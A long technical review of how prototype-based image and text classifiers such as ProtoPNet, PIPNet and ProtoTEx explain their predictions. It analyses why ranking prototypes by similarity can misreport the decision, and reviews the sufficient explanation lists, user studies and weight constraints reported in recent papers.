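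The error came from the similarity as well as the weight. If a fish crow has no hooked beak, a prototype for hooked beaks should hardly match it, and a similarity of zero contributes nothing however large its weight. The backbone produced a misleading match, and the head then gave that match a lot of influence. Better weights or better similarities might have corrected the error.

This second diagnosis relies on the labels "beak" and "feather", which are not part of the network but were chosen by Saralajew and colleagues after looking at the ten training patches that best match each prototype. Nauta and colleagues provide some support for reading PIPNet's prototypes as body parts. They checked the ten best patches for each prototype against the part locations marked in the bird photographs, and on average about 93 per cent of the patches contained the same part. That result supports "beak"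 more than "hook-like", because the marks give a part's position but not its shape. Each patch is also 32 pixels wide in a photograph 224 pixels wide, so a patch centred on a beak can include much of the face.

Some prototypes don't correspond to a single part. Nauta and colleagues mention one that seems to stand for anything bright blue. In *Personalized Interpretability*, Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025) show PIPNet prototypes that mix two visual ideas, such as throats and heads of different colours, and they built a tool that lets users split such a prototype in two. Saralajew and colleagues themselves warn that people's expectations can shape how they read the parts that deep prototype networks learn. These problems make it less certain that the stronger match in the crow case was the better evidence about the bird, although the weaker match still outweighed it because of its larger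 weight.

### How common the reversals are

Saralajew and colleagues don't report how often PIPNet's weights override the closest prototype. They chose the crow and the tanager to illustrate a problem, so the two cases aren't a random sample. PIPNet classifies 84.3 per cent of the roughly 5,900 test photographs correctly and gets about 900 wrong. The weights may have caused many of those errors or only a few. Overrides may also be common among the correct predictions, and checking only the errors would miss them. The researchers also retrained PIPNet with probability weights and measured the change in accuracy, but that change doesn't show how often the original weights override the closest prototype either.

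Later work addresses the question only indirectly. Schlinge and colleagues trained their own PIPNets, with a coarser grid of 7 by 7 patches, and altered the test photographs slightly with blur, noise and shifts in brightness, among other changes. These changes affected the prototypes' similarity ranking more than the similarities themselves, which suggests that the five closest prototypes are often nearly tied. The class scores sometimes moved more than the similarities did, and Schlinge and colleagues independently conclude that PIPNet's classification layer amplifies small differences in similarity. However, the predicted class remained fairly stable, so the amplification often didn't change it.

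*Beyond Patches* (2025) compares a new network, PCMNet, with PIPNet and ProtoPNet by removing the most important concepts from the decision and measuring how much accuracy falls. A large fall shows that the network relied on those concepts, but the most important concept may not be the closest prototype. Soria and colleagues count how many of the closest prototypes are needed to guarantee PIPNet's prediction. That number can be high even for a photograph without a reversal, because the guarantee must hold whatever the remaining prototypes could contribute.

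PIPNet's creators don't seem to have replied to the objection directly. Two of them, Jörg Schlötterer and Christin Seifert, later worked on the survey by Elhadri and colleagues, which describes the quality and number of prototypes as the field's main problem. The survey considers ProtoPNet interpretable partly because its linear decision layer is easy to analyse. That is fair for the layer as a whole, but it doesn't explain why a species should have a weight of 14.1.

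A better answer is that PIPNet adds up contributions from its prototypes. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), a paper about classifying chest X-rays, explains a PIPNet prediction by the prototypes that contribute most. Nauta and colleagues define a class's score as a weighted sum and never claim that the closest prototype determines the prediction. On this account, the network misclassifies the crow photograph but can still explain its prediction correctly if the explanation shows the beak's contribution. However, the account does not make the weights of different species comparable or establish how often the weights override the closest match.

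### What a count would involve

A researcher could find the rate without training a new network. Nauta and colleagues have published their code, so the researcher could run the test photographs through a trained PIPNet, record every similarity and compare the predicted species with that of the closest prototype.

The main difficulty is that PIPNet's prototypes don't belong to species. Assigning each prototype to the species for which it has the largest weight would be circular, since the count is supposed to test those weights. A better method would assign a prototype to every species in whose training photographs it regularly appears. The shared head prototype would then belong to both tanagers, and a photograph would count as a reversal only if the network predicted a third species. The count should exclude prototypes with no weight for any species.

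Near-ties would need separate treatment. If one prototype has a similarity of 0.98 and another 0.97, it hardly matters which of them the prediction agrees with, and Schlinge and colleagues' results suggest that such cases are frequent. A count should therefore give the rate of disagreement for several minimum leads in similarity, such as 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5. A high rate at a lead of 0.5 would be much stronger evidence against the usual explanation than a high rate overall.

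The researcher could then set all the non-zero weights to the same value and recompute the scores. Reversals that disappear would be due to unequal weights, as Saralajew and colleagues propose for the crow, while those that remain would come from adding up several matches. Comparing the predictions with the true species would also show how often the head's prediction was correct when it differed from the closest prototype's class. If it was usually correct, making the network always predict the class of the closest prototype would simplify the explanation but cause more errors.

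## Why ranking prototypes by similarity misreports the decision

ProtoPNet has 2,000 bird prototypes, too many to look through to understand one prediction, so an explanation usually shows only the closest few. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, note that many image models present the ten most similar prototypes to represent the whole model. Choosing prototypes by similarity ignores the weights, so it can omit the prototypes that decided the class and include ones that made no difference.

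### Three rankings of the same prototypes

An explanation could instead rank prototypes by their contribution to the predicted class, or by their margin contribution, which also takes a rival class into account. A small invented example shows how far the three rankings can differ. Suppose two bird species, A and B, share a head prototype, a wing prototype and a tail prototype. The head has a weight of 5 for both species. The wing has a weight of 1 for A and 4 for B, and the tail has 4 for A and 1 for B. For one photograph, the numbers are:

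| Prototype | Similarity | Contribution to A | Contribution to B | Margin contribution, B over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.9 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Wing | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.4 | +1.8 |
| Tail | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| *Total* | | *7.1* | *7.4* | *+0.3* |

The network predicts B. The head ranks first by both similarity and contribution, supplying 4.5 of B's 7.4 points. But it also gives A 4.5 points, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. The wing decides the prediction because it puts B ahead by 1.8 points and the tail reduces that lead by only 1.5.

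Deleting the prototypes one at a time confirms this. B still wins without the head prototype, by 2.9 to 2.6, but A wins without the wing prototype, by 6.5 to 5.0. When the final layer is linear, deleting a prototype reduces B's lead by exactly that prototype's margin contribution, so the result of each deletion is known in advance. Someone using either of the other two rankings to correct a wrong prediction of B would waste time on the head prototype.

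Another weakness of ranking by contribution is that the order can change even when the predictions don't. Adding the same number to all of a prototype's weights never changes a prediction, so the head's two weights could both be 1 instead of 5. B would then win by 3.8 to 3.5, with the same lead and probabilities as before, but the head's contribution to B would drop to 0.9, putting the wing first with 2.4. The margin contributions would not change. One requirement for a faithful explanation in *Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) is that two models with identical predictions should receive identical attributions. Ranking by contribution violates this requirement here, while ranking by margin contribution meets it.

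Margins depend on which rival class is chosen for comparison. Suppose a third species, C, has weights of 1 for the head, 6 for the wing and 4 for the tail, which gives it a score of 6.5. Compared with C, the head puts B ahead by 3.6, while the wing and the tail count against B by 1.2 and 1.5. So the head explains why the network chose B over C but not why it chose B over A. With 200 species, every prediction has 199 lists of margins, one for each rival. The runner-up is a sensible default rival, but a bird-watcher who expected a different species would need the list for that species.

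The rankings differ less when each prototype counts only towards its own class. Each of the predicted class's prototypes then contributes the same amount to that class as to the margin, and the margin ranking only adds the rival's prototypes, with minus signs. Wolf and colleagues score ProtoPNet's prototypes under this assumption. They subtract an equal share of a term that covers all classes from each prototype's weighted distance. This cannot change the order. If the weights are also equal, ranking by similarity gives the same order, as in the woodpecker example. Contribution and margin differ in networks such as PIPNet, where classes share prototypes.

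PIPNet classified a fish crow as a raven. Ranking the prototypes by similarity would put the feather prototype first, next to the label "raven", even though it supported the crow. Ranking them by margin would show that the hooked beak counted for the raven and the feather counted against it.

### Text classifiers that ignored their own weights

In *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models*, Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025) found this problem in networks that classify text. These networks use a language model to turn a text into a vector, then compare that vector with the prototypes. To explain a prediction, they show people the training texts nearest to a few selected prototypes.

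Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022, *PROTOTEX*) built ProtoTEx to detect propaganda in sentences from news articles. It has 20 prototypes and, like ProtoPNet, a linear layer without a constant term. To explain a prediction, Das and colleagues rank the prototypes by closeness to the sentence and call the top ones the "most influential". They describe the explanations as "faithful by design" because a linear layer connects the prototypes to the prediction. That reason would justify an explanation that used the layer's weights, but their ranking doesn't use them.

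*Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023) does much the same with a network that assigns an equal number of prototypes to each class. Its weights start at ProtoPNet's values of 1 and −0.5, and its explanations show the five most similar prototypes. All three researchers also worked on the 2025 paper, which therefore partly corrects their own work.

ProtoPatient, from *This Patient Looks Like That Patient* (van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2022), avoids the problem. It predicts diagnoses from hospital admission notes, using one prototype for each of 1,266 diagnoses. The score for a diagnosis depends only on the distance to its prototype, with no weights that a similarity ranking would leave out, so the closest prototype always belongs to the diagnosis with the highest score.

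Koulogeorge and colleagues measure a prototype's influence by its contribution. They illustrate the resulting error with a ProtoTEx that has five prototypes and classifies sentences from SST5, a set of film reviews graded from very negative to very positive. Some of its weights are negative, so it can be unclear which prototype counted most, even after multiplying the weights by the similarities. A class may be predicted mainly because the other classes' scores were lowered. Suppose one prototype adds 2 points to the predicted class and another takes 3 points from its closest rival. The second did more to decide the outcome, but it does not appear among the contributions to the predicted class. The margin contributions, 2 and 3, reflect both effects.

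The SST5 case shows that the problem can occur in a trained network, but not how often it does. Koulogeorge and colleagues argue that no existing measure of faithfulness applies to explanations by whole examples. That may be true, but they could still have counted how often the closest prototype differed from the one with the largest contribution.

Xie and colleagues had earlier reported evidence for the similarity ranking. When they set the weights of Proto-lm's most similar prototypes to zero, the predicted class's score generally fell further as they removed more of them. Removing the least similar ones had little effect. So the closest prototypes supply much of the score as a group, but the test doesn't measure the predicted class's lead over other classes. In the example with the three bird parts, removing the head would cut B's score by 61 per cent without changing the prediction, while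 removing the wing would cut it by only 32 per cent and change the prediction to A.

### Faithful Retrieval

The remedy that Koulogeorge and colleagues propose for the ranking is called Faithful Retrieval. An explanation with $k$ prototypes must show the $k$ largest values of

$$w_{\hat{c}j}\, s_j ,$$

where $\hat{c}$ is the predicted class, and all the weights must be positive. In practice they also allow weights of zero. They replace ProtoTEx's negative weights with zeros during training. In Proto-lm they wait until training is over and then set each prototype's weights for all classes but its own to zero.

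An explanation that reports the numbers the head adds up is better than one that ranks prototypes by closeness, because it shows when a distant prototype with a large weight outweighs the closest one. But people may find this explanation less convincing, because the distant prototype looks less like the input.

Faithful Retrieval also does not account for the rival class. All six weights in the bird example are positive, as the rule requires, yet Faithful Retrieval would still rank the bird's head first. This omission matters little for Proto-lm, where each prototype ends up counting towards only one class, but it matters more for ProtoTEx, whose prototypes can support several. Requiring positive weights does not help, because any classification head has an equivalent with positive weights.

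In their appendix, Koulogeorge and colleagues describe ProtoTEx's "similarities" as raw distances, so a larger number means a *worse* match. If so, multiplying them by positive weights gives the largest contributions to prototypes that are far from the text, and Faithful Retrieval would tend to select examples that the text does not resemble. Those examples could still reflect the computation accurately, but a reader who assumed they were similar to the text would misunderstand it completely.

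### The effect on accuracy

Koulogeorge and colleagues tested their changes on five tasks with up to five language models. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Network | Average change | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proto-lm | +0.72 | +9.7 | −5.5 |
| ProtoTEx | −2.94 | +2.3 | −14.5 |
| ProtoPatient | +0.64 | +4.3 | −4.1 |

They describe the losses as minor, which is fair for Proto-lm and ProtoPatient but not for ProtoTEx. With the language model BERT-base, ProtoTEx fell from 90.3 to 82.0 per cent on QNLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question. On RTE, a test of whether one statement follows from another, it fell from 66.7 to 53.0 per cent, barely better than guessing between two answers. Most of the losses occurred with BERT, RoBERTa and BART. With ELECTRA and Llama-2, ProtoTEx lost only about half a point on average. Proto-lm's average gain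 is also less reliable than it looks, because more than half of it comes from one result, BERT-base's improvement from 84.3 to 94.0 per cent at classifying abstracts about cancer.

These figures do not isolate Faithful Retrieval's effect on accuracy, because every run also included Faithful Projection, which moves each prototype onto the nearest training example, as ProtoPNet's second training stage does. Faithful Projection corrects a different mismatch in ProtoTEx and Proto-lm, whose prototypes were not identical to the texts that represented them in explanations. Changing the ranking affects only what people see, so any change in accuracy must come from the limits on the weights or from the projection.

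No experiment in the appendix separates the effect of projection from the effect of limiting the weights. Koulogeorge and colleagues vary the amount of data available for projection, test the networks on film reviews and tweets from other collections, and compare them with nearest-neighbour classifiers. ProtoPatient provides a partial answer because it has no weights to limit, so its results reflect projection alone. On average, projection did no harm in that model.

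For ProtoTEx, they suspect that projection caused the losses. Its prototypes are not assigned to classes from the start, so projection may move a prototype that supports one class onto a training example from another. This is plausible, because requiring positive weights does not restrict which predictions ProtoTEx can make. The requirement could still make training harder. Training with positive weights but no projection would test this.

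### What people infer from similar examples

*Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), a position paper on explaining predictions from tables of data, cites the *representativeness heuristic* as a reason to explain predictions with prototypes. This heuristic is people's habit of judging how likely something is by how closely it matches a typical case. But the habit can mislead them when a close match has little influence on the network's prediction.

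Davoodi and colleagues tested whether people could tell from such explanations which class a network had chosen. They showed online workers a photograph with its ten most similar prototypes, sorted by similarity and labelled with class numbers, but did not show them the weights. The workers read that the system chooses a class by how similar and how frequent its prototypes are, and then guessed its choice. They were right for 96.0 per cent of ProtoPNet's predictions and between 85 and 93 per cent for three related networks, but only 48.8 per cent for ProtoPool, in which classes share prototypes.

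The high scores come from a favourable selection. Davoodi and colleagues used only photographs for which the network would have made the same prediction from those ten prototypes alone, which excluded the cases in which the list was most likely to mislead. In their preliminary test on the bird photographs, most of ProtoPNet's predictions stayed the same when it used only the ten closest prototypes, so the usual explanation is often adequate for that network. But ProtoPool, which has 202 prototypes, kept 12 per cent of its predictions with the closest ten and 39 per cent with the closest 100. ProtoPool's explanations show class weights next to the most similar prototypes, as Elhadri and colleagues illustrate, but these weights cannot help if the prototypes that decided the class are missing from the list.

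Koulogeorge and colleagues left image networks out of their experiments because they knew of no unfaithful ones. The ProtoPool result is a reason to think that image networks can be unfaithful too. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) has since shown that a ProtoPNet-style explanation can fit two different predictions equally well.

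Das and colleagues ran two studies with ProtoTEx's explanations, using 20 sentences and collecting 540 responses. People who saw the explanation's five training examples predicted the network's answer correctly 50 per cent of the time, compared with 43.3 per cent for random examples and 40 per cent for guessing. The explanations also affected how well people recognized propaganda themselves. Without help, they were correct 59 per cent of the time. When they saw the explanation and the network's answer together, their accuracy rose to 84 per cent if the network was right and fell to 26 per cent if it was wrong. Seeing the answer accounts for part of that fall, but the examples alone also lowered accuracy to 38 per cent when the network was wrong.

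Xie and colleagues report much better results for Proto-lm. People who saw its five most similar prototypes matched its answers 90 per cent of the time on film reviews and 92 per cent on QNLI. But the networks tested were right about 95 per cent of the time or more, so a person who ignored the explanation and answered correctly would have matched them nearly always. Cases where the network is wrong are more informative, and in those cases people matched ProtoTEx's answer only 43 per cent of the time.

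None of these studies compared different rankings of the same network's prototypes. Researchers could compare them by asking people which prototype they would have to remove to change the prediction. In the bird example, people who saw only the similarities would probably choose the head, while those who saw the margin contributions would have the information to choose the wing.

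## How many of the closest prototypes it takes to guarantee the class

An explanation that lists the closest prototypes could be lengthened until the list guarantees the predicted class. Soria and colleagues worked out the length needed for ProtoPNet in 2025 and for other networks in August 2026. For bird photographs, the average length needed ranges from 18 to 427 prototypes depending on the network, while the usual explanation shows about ten.

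### One explanation, two classes

The method comes from formal explainable AI, a field that looks for explanations from which the prediction logically follows. An *abductive explanation* is a set of facts about an input such that every input sharing those facts gets the same class. For images, the facts are normally the values of certain pixels. Finding a suitable set of pixels takes a great deal of computation, and the result means little to most people. Soria and colleagues use facts about similarities instead, and call the result an *abductive latent explanation*, after the latent space in which the network compares vectors. A set of facts $E$ explains the class $c$ if

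$$\text{for every input } x:\quad x \text{ fits } E \;\Rightarrow\; \text{class}(x) = c .$$

A list of top prototypes contains more facts than the similarities printed on it. It also implies that no unlisted prototype has a higher similarity than the lowest one listed. Even so, the list can fit inputs from different classes, as Soria and colleagues demonstrate with an invented network that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins:

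| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, image 1 | Similarity, image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| *Score for emperor* | | | *47* | *137* |
| *Score for royal* | | | *115* | *115* |

The network classifies image 1 as a royal penguin. A one-prototype explanation is that the image shows a royal beak, with a similarity of 8. Image 2 fits this explanation equally well, since its royal beak also has a similarity of 8 and no other prototype has a higher similarity. But the network classifies image 2 as an emperor penguin. This reversal happens because weaker matches to the emperor's beak and neck patch together add 130 points to the emperor score.

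### Adding prototypes until one class must win

To find a list that is long enough, Soria and colleagues use a simple procedure, which they call the top-k algorithm:

1. Put the closest prototype on the list.
2. Assume that each unlisted prototype could have any similarity between the lowest possible value, which is 0 for ProtoPNet, and the lowest similarity on the list.
3. For each rival class, give every unlisted prototype whichever of those two values helps the rival more, and compare the scores.
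4. Stop if the predicted class still beats every rival. Otherwise, add the next closest prototype and return to step 2.

The comparison in step 3 uses margin contributions. Let $c$ be the predicted class, $k$ a rival and $t$ the lowest similarity on the list. If similarities can't fall below zero, the smallest possible lead of $c$ over $k$ is

$$\sum_{j\ \text{listed}} (w_{cj}-w_{kj})\,s_j \;+\; t \sum_{\substack{j\ \text{unlisted}\\ w_{cj}<w_{kj}}} (w_{cj}-w_{kj}) .$$

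The first sum is what the listed prototypes contribute to the lead, and the second is the most that the unlisted ones could subtract from it. Adding a prototype to the list replaces its worst-case value with its known value and usually lowers $t$, so the smallest possible lead never decreases.

Image 1 needs two prototypes to guarantee the royal penguin. If the list has only the royal beak, the first three prototypes in the table could each have a similarity of 8 and the crests 0, and the emperor would win by 216 to 120. Adding the neck patch limits the remaining similarities to 3, so the emperor's best case is 81 points against 95. Image 2 needs four of the five, because the royal crests have a weight of 15 and could change the result until the list includes their similarity.

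It would be a mistake to conclude that reversals always need longer lists. Suppose class A has one prototype, class B has two, and all the weights are 1. For some photograph, A's prototype has a similarity of 0.9 and B's have 0.5 and 0.1, so A wins by 0.9 to 0.6. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

| Similarities listed | A's score | B's highest possible score | Is A certain to win? |
|---|---|---|---|
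| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | No |
| 0.9, 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | No |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Yes |

The list has to include every prototype in the network, although the closest one belongs to the predicted class.

Suppose instead that A has two prototypes with a weight of 1 and similarities of 0.9 and 0.1, while B has one with a weight of 3 and a similarity of 0.8. This produces a reversal, because B wins by 2.4 to 1.0 even though the closest prototype belongs to A. Yet the two closest prototypes are enough to guarantee B, since the similarity of A's other prototype can't exceed 0.8 and A can't score more than 1.7. The length of the list therefore doesn't show whether the closest prototype belongs to the predicted class. A long list means only that the first few prototypes leave the class open.

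### The lists that ProtoPNet needs

Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven image collections, starting with ten prototypes per class. The average lengths of the lists were:

| Images | Prototypes at the start | All predictions | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-200-2011) | 2,000 | 239 | 217 | 352 |
| Cars | 1,960 | 25 | 12 | 141 |
| Pets | 370 | 78 | 68 | 123 |
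| Flowers | 1,020 | 288 | 194 | 526 |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 100 | 41 | 37 | 62 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 1,000 | 897 | 868 | 941 |
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 9 | 9 | none sampled |

Only the digits have an average below ten. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all the usual ProtoPNet explanations for these models are misleading, meaning that another class could fit them. The averages alone can't establish "nearly all", especially for correctly classified cars, where many lists could have ten or fewer prototypes even though the average is 12. *Towards Abductive Latent Explanations*, which Soria, Chihani and colleagues presented at a workshop in October 2025, gives stronger evidence for an earlier bird network. It reports that the ten closest prototypes were never enough for that network and that the average list had 427. However, the network classified only 68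 per cent of the test photographs correctly, compared with 84 per cent for the later one.

Wrong predictions needed longer lists in both papers. In the workshop paper, lists averaged 306 prototypes for correct predictions and 673 for wrong ones. Soria and colleagues suggest using the length of the list as a sign that the network is uncertain. This makes sense, since a class that wins by a small margin is easy to overturn in the worst case. But the margin is much easier to compute, and neither paper tests whether the length of the list predicts errors better than the margin does.

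The researchers accept that nobody can read an explanation with hundreds of prototypes. They regard its length as a finding about the networks, and in the workshop paper they suggest that ProtoPNet's latent space may poorly separate prototypes of different species.

### How much of the length comes from the worst case

The top-k algorithm includes combinations of similarities that no photograph could produce. For example, it may include the case where a picture matches every unlisted prototype equally well, even when those prototypes are far apart in the latent space. A list that passes the test guarantees the class, but a shorter one might be enough for every real photograph.

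Soria and colleagues also tried two methods that use the distances between prototypes to exclude some of these combinations. The simpler one uses the triangle inequality to limit many unknown distances based on one known distance. For example, if a patch of the photograph is at distance 1 from one prototype, and a second prototype is at distance 5 from the first, then the patch must be between 4 and 6 away from the second.

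These lists contain pairs of a patch and a prototype, whereas the top-k lists contain only prototypes. To compare them, Soria and colleagues multiply the length of each top-k list by the number of patches, which is 49 for the bird photographs. Correct bird predictions then needed about 10,600 pairs with the top-k algorithm but only 671 with the triangle inequality. Much of the length of the top-k lists may therefore come from combinations that can't occur. But 671 pairs is still about 14 per patch, and wrong predictions needed all 98,000 pairs even with the triangle inequality.

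When Davoodi and colleagues removed all but the ten closest prototypes, most of ProtoPNet's bird predictions stayed the same. The top-k algorithm instead lets the other prototypes take whatever values would most favor a rival class. The ten closest prototypes are therefore usually enough to reproduce ProtoPNet's prediction, but not to guarantee it.

The guarantee is also based on the similarities that the network computes. As the workshop paper points out, it assumes that the backbone has represented the image properly. If the network computes a high similarity where a person sees no resemblance, a sufficient list will include that match as if it were correct.

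### Other architectures

In *Beyond $L_2$*, Soria and colleagues extended the method to networks that measure similarity in other ways. They trained ProtoPNet, PIPNet, TesNet, which compares the directions of vectors, and a version of ProtoPNet with Gaussian prototypes. They also trained ProtoPool, but only succeeded on the bird photographs. The table gives the average length of the top-k list, its spread and, in brackets, the average share of all the network's prototypes:

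| Network | Birds | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 314 ± 218 (16%) | 199 ± 254 (19.5%) | 99 ± 72 (26.6%) |
| Gaussian | 95 ± 211 (4.7%) | 257 ± 237 (25.2%) | 63 ± 34 (17.1%) |
| ProtoPool | 67 ± 44 (30.5%) | | |
| TesNet | 58 ± 156 (2.9%) | 295 ± 166 (28.9%) | 16 (4.4%) |
| PIPNet | 18 ± 38 (2.3%) | 135 ± 29 (17.6%) | 131 ± 13 (17.0%) |

ProtoPNet's share for birds and TesNet's length for pets are calculations that assume ten prototypes per class.

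All these averages are above ten, most of them far above. For birds, though, the spreads for PIPNet, TesNet and the Gaussian network are more than twice the averages. Since a list can't have fewer than one prototype, a few very long lists probably raise the averages. The typical photograph may therefore need far fewer than 58 prototypes in TesNet or 18 in PIPNet.

The ranking of the networks varies between collections. PIPNet needs the fewest prototypes for birds and flowers but the most for pets, while TesNet needs the most for flowers and the fewest for pets. Each result comes from a single trained network, and training greatly affects the number needed. The ProtoPNet in the 2025 paper needed 239 prototypes for birds and the one here needed 314, although both were about 84 per cent accurate. Smaller differences than this between architectures are therefore weak evidence that one design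 needs fewer prototypes than another.

The lengths of these lists also depend on how many prototypes a network has. Soria and colleagues didn't prune their networks, and they point out that pruning would shorten the lists. They recommend instead comparing the share of a network's prototypes that its lists include, which can completely change how the networks rank. For birds, ProtoPool's lists are about a fifth as long as ProtoPNet's but include almost twice as large a share of the prototypes, because ProtoPool has only about 220. However, adding prototypes that never match anything would make a network's share smaller without shortening any explanation.

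The ProtoPool result is also hard to reconcile with Davoodi and colleagues' finding that their ProtoPool kept only 39 per cent of its predictions when it used the 100 closest prototypes. A guaranteed list must give the same class even if every unlisted similarity is zero, so an average guaranteed list of 67 prototypes suggests that 100 should usually be enough. The two groups trained different networks and may have removed prototypes in different ways, but it is unclear from either paper which result is more typical of ProtoPool.

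### Why a sparse head can need fewer

Carmichael and colleagues instead measure an explanation's size by counting the numbers needed to calculate one class's score. For ProtoPNet on the bird photographs, this takes 4,000 numbers, a similarity and a weight for each prototype. It takes only ten with their own classification head, which adds up the similarities of the class's ten prototypes. Those ten numbers give the class's score but don't by themselves rule out a higher score for another class.

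If a class's ten prototypes have the ten highest similarities in the network, and those similarities are not all equal, no other class can win. Each of another class's ten prototypes can at most equal the lowest of those similarities, so that class's total must be smaller. The same reasoning applies to ProtoPNet's starting weights, under which the class with the largest total similarity wins. When a trained ProtoPNet needs hundreds of prototypes to guarantee the class, either prototypes of other species are among the closest matches or the retrained weights between classes make the guarantee harder to reach.

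Even very small weights can do this, just as they can add up to a reversal. In a ProtoPNet for 200 species, 1,980 prototypes belong to neither the predicted species nor a given rival. Suppose half of them favour the rival by a weight difference of 0.01, and the other half favour the predicted species equally. These effects would largely cancel out in a real photograph, but the algorithm assumes the worst case, in which the first half have the highest possible similarity, $t$, and the second half have zero. If none of them is on the list, the rival gains $990 \times 0.01 \times t = 9.9\,t$, almost as much as it could gain from ten unlisted prototypes of its own with a weight of 1.

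PIPNet's head avoids most of this because most of its weights are zero and none are negative. Most unlisted prototypes therefore can't raise a given rival's score, and none can lower the predicted class's score. Once the list includes the few prototypes with a nonzero weight for the predicted class, that class's score is known exactly. If a rival has five unlisted prototypes with an average weight of 14, and the lowest similarity on the list is 0.05, those prototypes can add at most 5 × 14 × 0.05 = 3.5 points to the rival's score.

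PIPNet's similarities also help, because only about ten relevant prototypes exceed 0.1 in an average bird photograph. A list slightly longer than ten can therefore bring the limit on all the remaining similarities close to zero, which fits the average of 18.

It is less clear why PIPNet needs more than 130 prototypes for flowers and pets. One possible reason is that the top-k algorithm must list prototypes in order of similarity, including those with no weight for any class. If a network has many of these and they often match strongly, they lengthen the list without affecting the prediction. Leaving them out of the count would test this explanation.

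Soria and colleagues' second method for PIPNet, which skips such prototypes, offers some support. It starts by listing every prototype that has a weight for the predicted class. This list is close to PIPNet's usual explanation, which Michalski and colleagues describe as showing the prototypes whose weight for that class is above a threshold. The method then assumes that every unlisted prototype could have a similarity of 1, finds the rival class with the highest possible score, and adds the prototype whose true similarity lowers that score most. It repeats this until no rival can win. The method reduced the average number of prototypes from 131 to 30 for pets and from 135 to 103 for flowers, but raised it from 18 to about 216 for birds.

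These lengths are close to the number of classes, which is 37 for pets, 102 for flowers and 200 for birds. This is roughly as expected, because if none of a rival class's prototypes are on the list, the photograph could match all of them perfectly. To rule out that rival, the list usually needs at least one of its prototypes that the photograph lacks. The few prototypes in PIPNet's usual explanation account for the predicted class's score, while most of the added ones are missing from the photograph and serve to exclude other classes.

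Soria and colleagues conclude that PIPNet has the shortest explanations on all three collections, with averages between 18 and 103 prototypes. They base this comparison on whichever method gives the shortest list in each case. The conclusion doesn't seem to hold for pets, where TesNet's 4.4 per cent would be about 16 prototypes, compared with PIPNet's 30. Their broader conclusion, that sparse heads without negative weights are easier to verify, is better supported because it follows from how the bounds work.

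None of this limits how unequal the non-zero weights can be. In the example from Saralajew and colleagues, PIPNet called a fish crow a raven. A sufficient list for that image would guarantee "raven" but start with the feather prototype that supported the crow class. A reader would still need the weights to see why that prototype did not determine the prediction.

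## Limits on the weights: non-negative, sparse, equal or averaged

PIPNet's weights cannot be negative, and most are zero. It still labelled a crow as a raven because its hooked-beak prototype counted for more than a closer match. Other designs use softer, stricter or simpler limits on the weights. Unequal weights, many weak matches or negative weights can each lead the head to predict a class that the closest prototype doesn't support, and each limit prevents only some of these three causes.

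### A penalty on weights for other classes

The most common limit is ProtoPNet's L1 penalty. Seven of the thirteen earlier architectures that Saralajew and colleagues compare use it, among them TesNet, ProtoPool and ProtoViT. While the head trains, it minimizes

$$\text{classification loss} + \lambda \sum_k \sum_{j \notin P_k} |w_{kj}| ,$$

where $P_k$ is the set of class $k$'s own prototypes and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls weights towards zero from both sides, so it discourages a positive weight for another class as much as a negative one.

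A short calculation shows when a negative weight survives. With the usual loss, a small increase in $w_{kj}$ changes the loss at the rate

$$g_{kj} = \text{average of } (p_k - y_k)\,s_j$$

over the training photographs. Here $p_k$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for photographs of that class and 0 for all others. A weight stays at zero only if $g_{kj}$ lies between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$ there. Above $\lambda$, making the weight negative lowers the loss by more than it adds to the penalty. This happens when prototype $j$ matches strongly on photographs that the network tends to mistake for class $k$. Negative weights are therefore most likely to survive between classes that the network confuses, where a small subtraction can easily change the prediction.

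Schlinge and colleagues divided the number of negative weights in each trained head by the number of positive ones, ignoring any weight within 0.001 of zero. They started the weights linking each prototype to other classes at 0 instead of ProtoPNet's −0.5, because they could not otherwise get a sparse head. Any negative weight in the finished network therefore came from training. In *ProtoMask* (2025), Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues took the same measurement with the same software, on both whole photographs and photographs cropped to the object. Where the table gives two figures, the first comes from the earlier paper.

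| Images | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, cropped | 0.25, 0.16 | 0.54, 0.32 |
| Birds, whole photograph | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Cars, cropped | 0.10, 0.14 | 0.11, 0.11 |
| Cars, whole photograph | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Dogs, cropped | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Dogs, whole photograph | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Ten kinds of animal in varied settings | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Visible attributes of animals | 0.95 | 0.24 |

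The same penalty can leave few or many negative weights in a ProtoPNet's head. For 200 bird species, the head has 400,000 weights. In Schlinge and colleagues' version for cropped photographs, about 2,800 of them were not zero, and a negative-to-positive ratio of 0.25 means that roughly 560 of those were negative, or about three per species. In Meinert and colleagues' version for whole photographs, about 65,000 weights were not zero and some 29,000 of those were negative, or nearly 150 per species.

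Cropping alone doesn't explain the difference, because ProtoPool's ratio for birds went the other way, from 0.32 to 0.01. Meinert and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for whole photographs, and those settings may matter as much as the cropping. The backbone's input matters too. Their network, ProtoMask, uses the same kind of penalty but compares prototypes with separate segments cut out of the photograph, and its ratio for birds was only 0.01 to 0.02.

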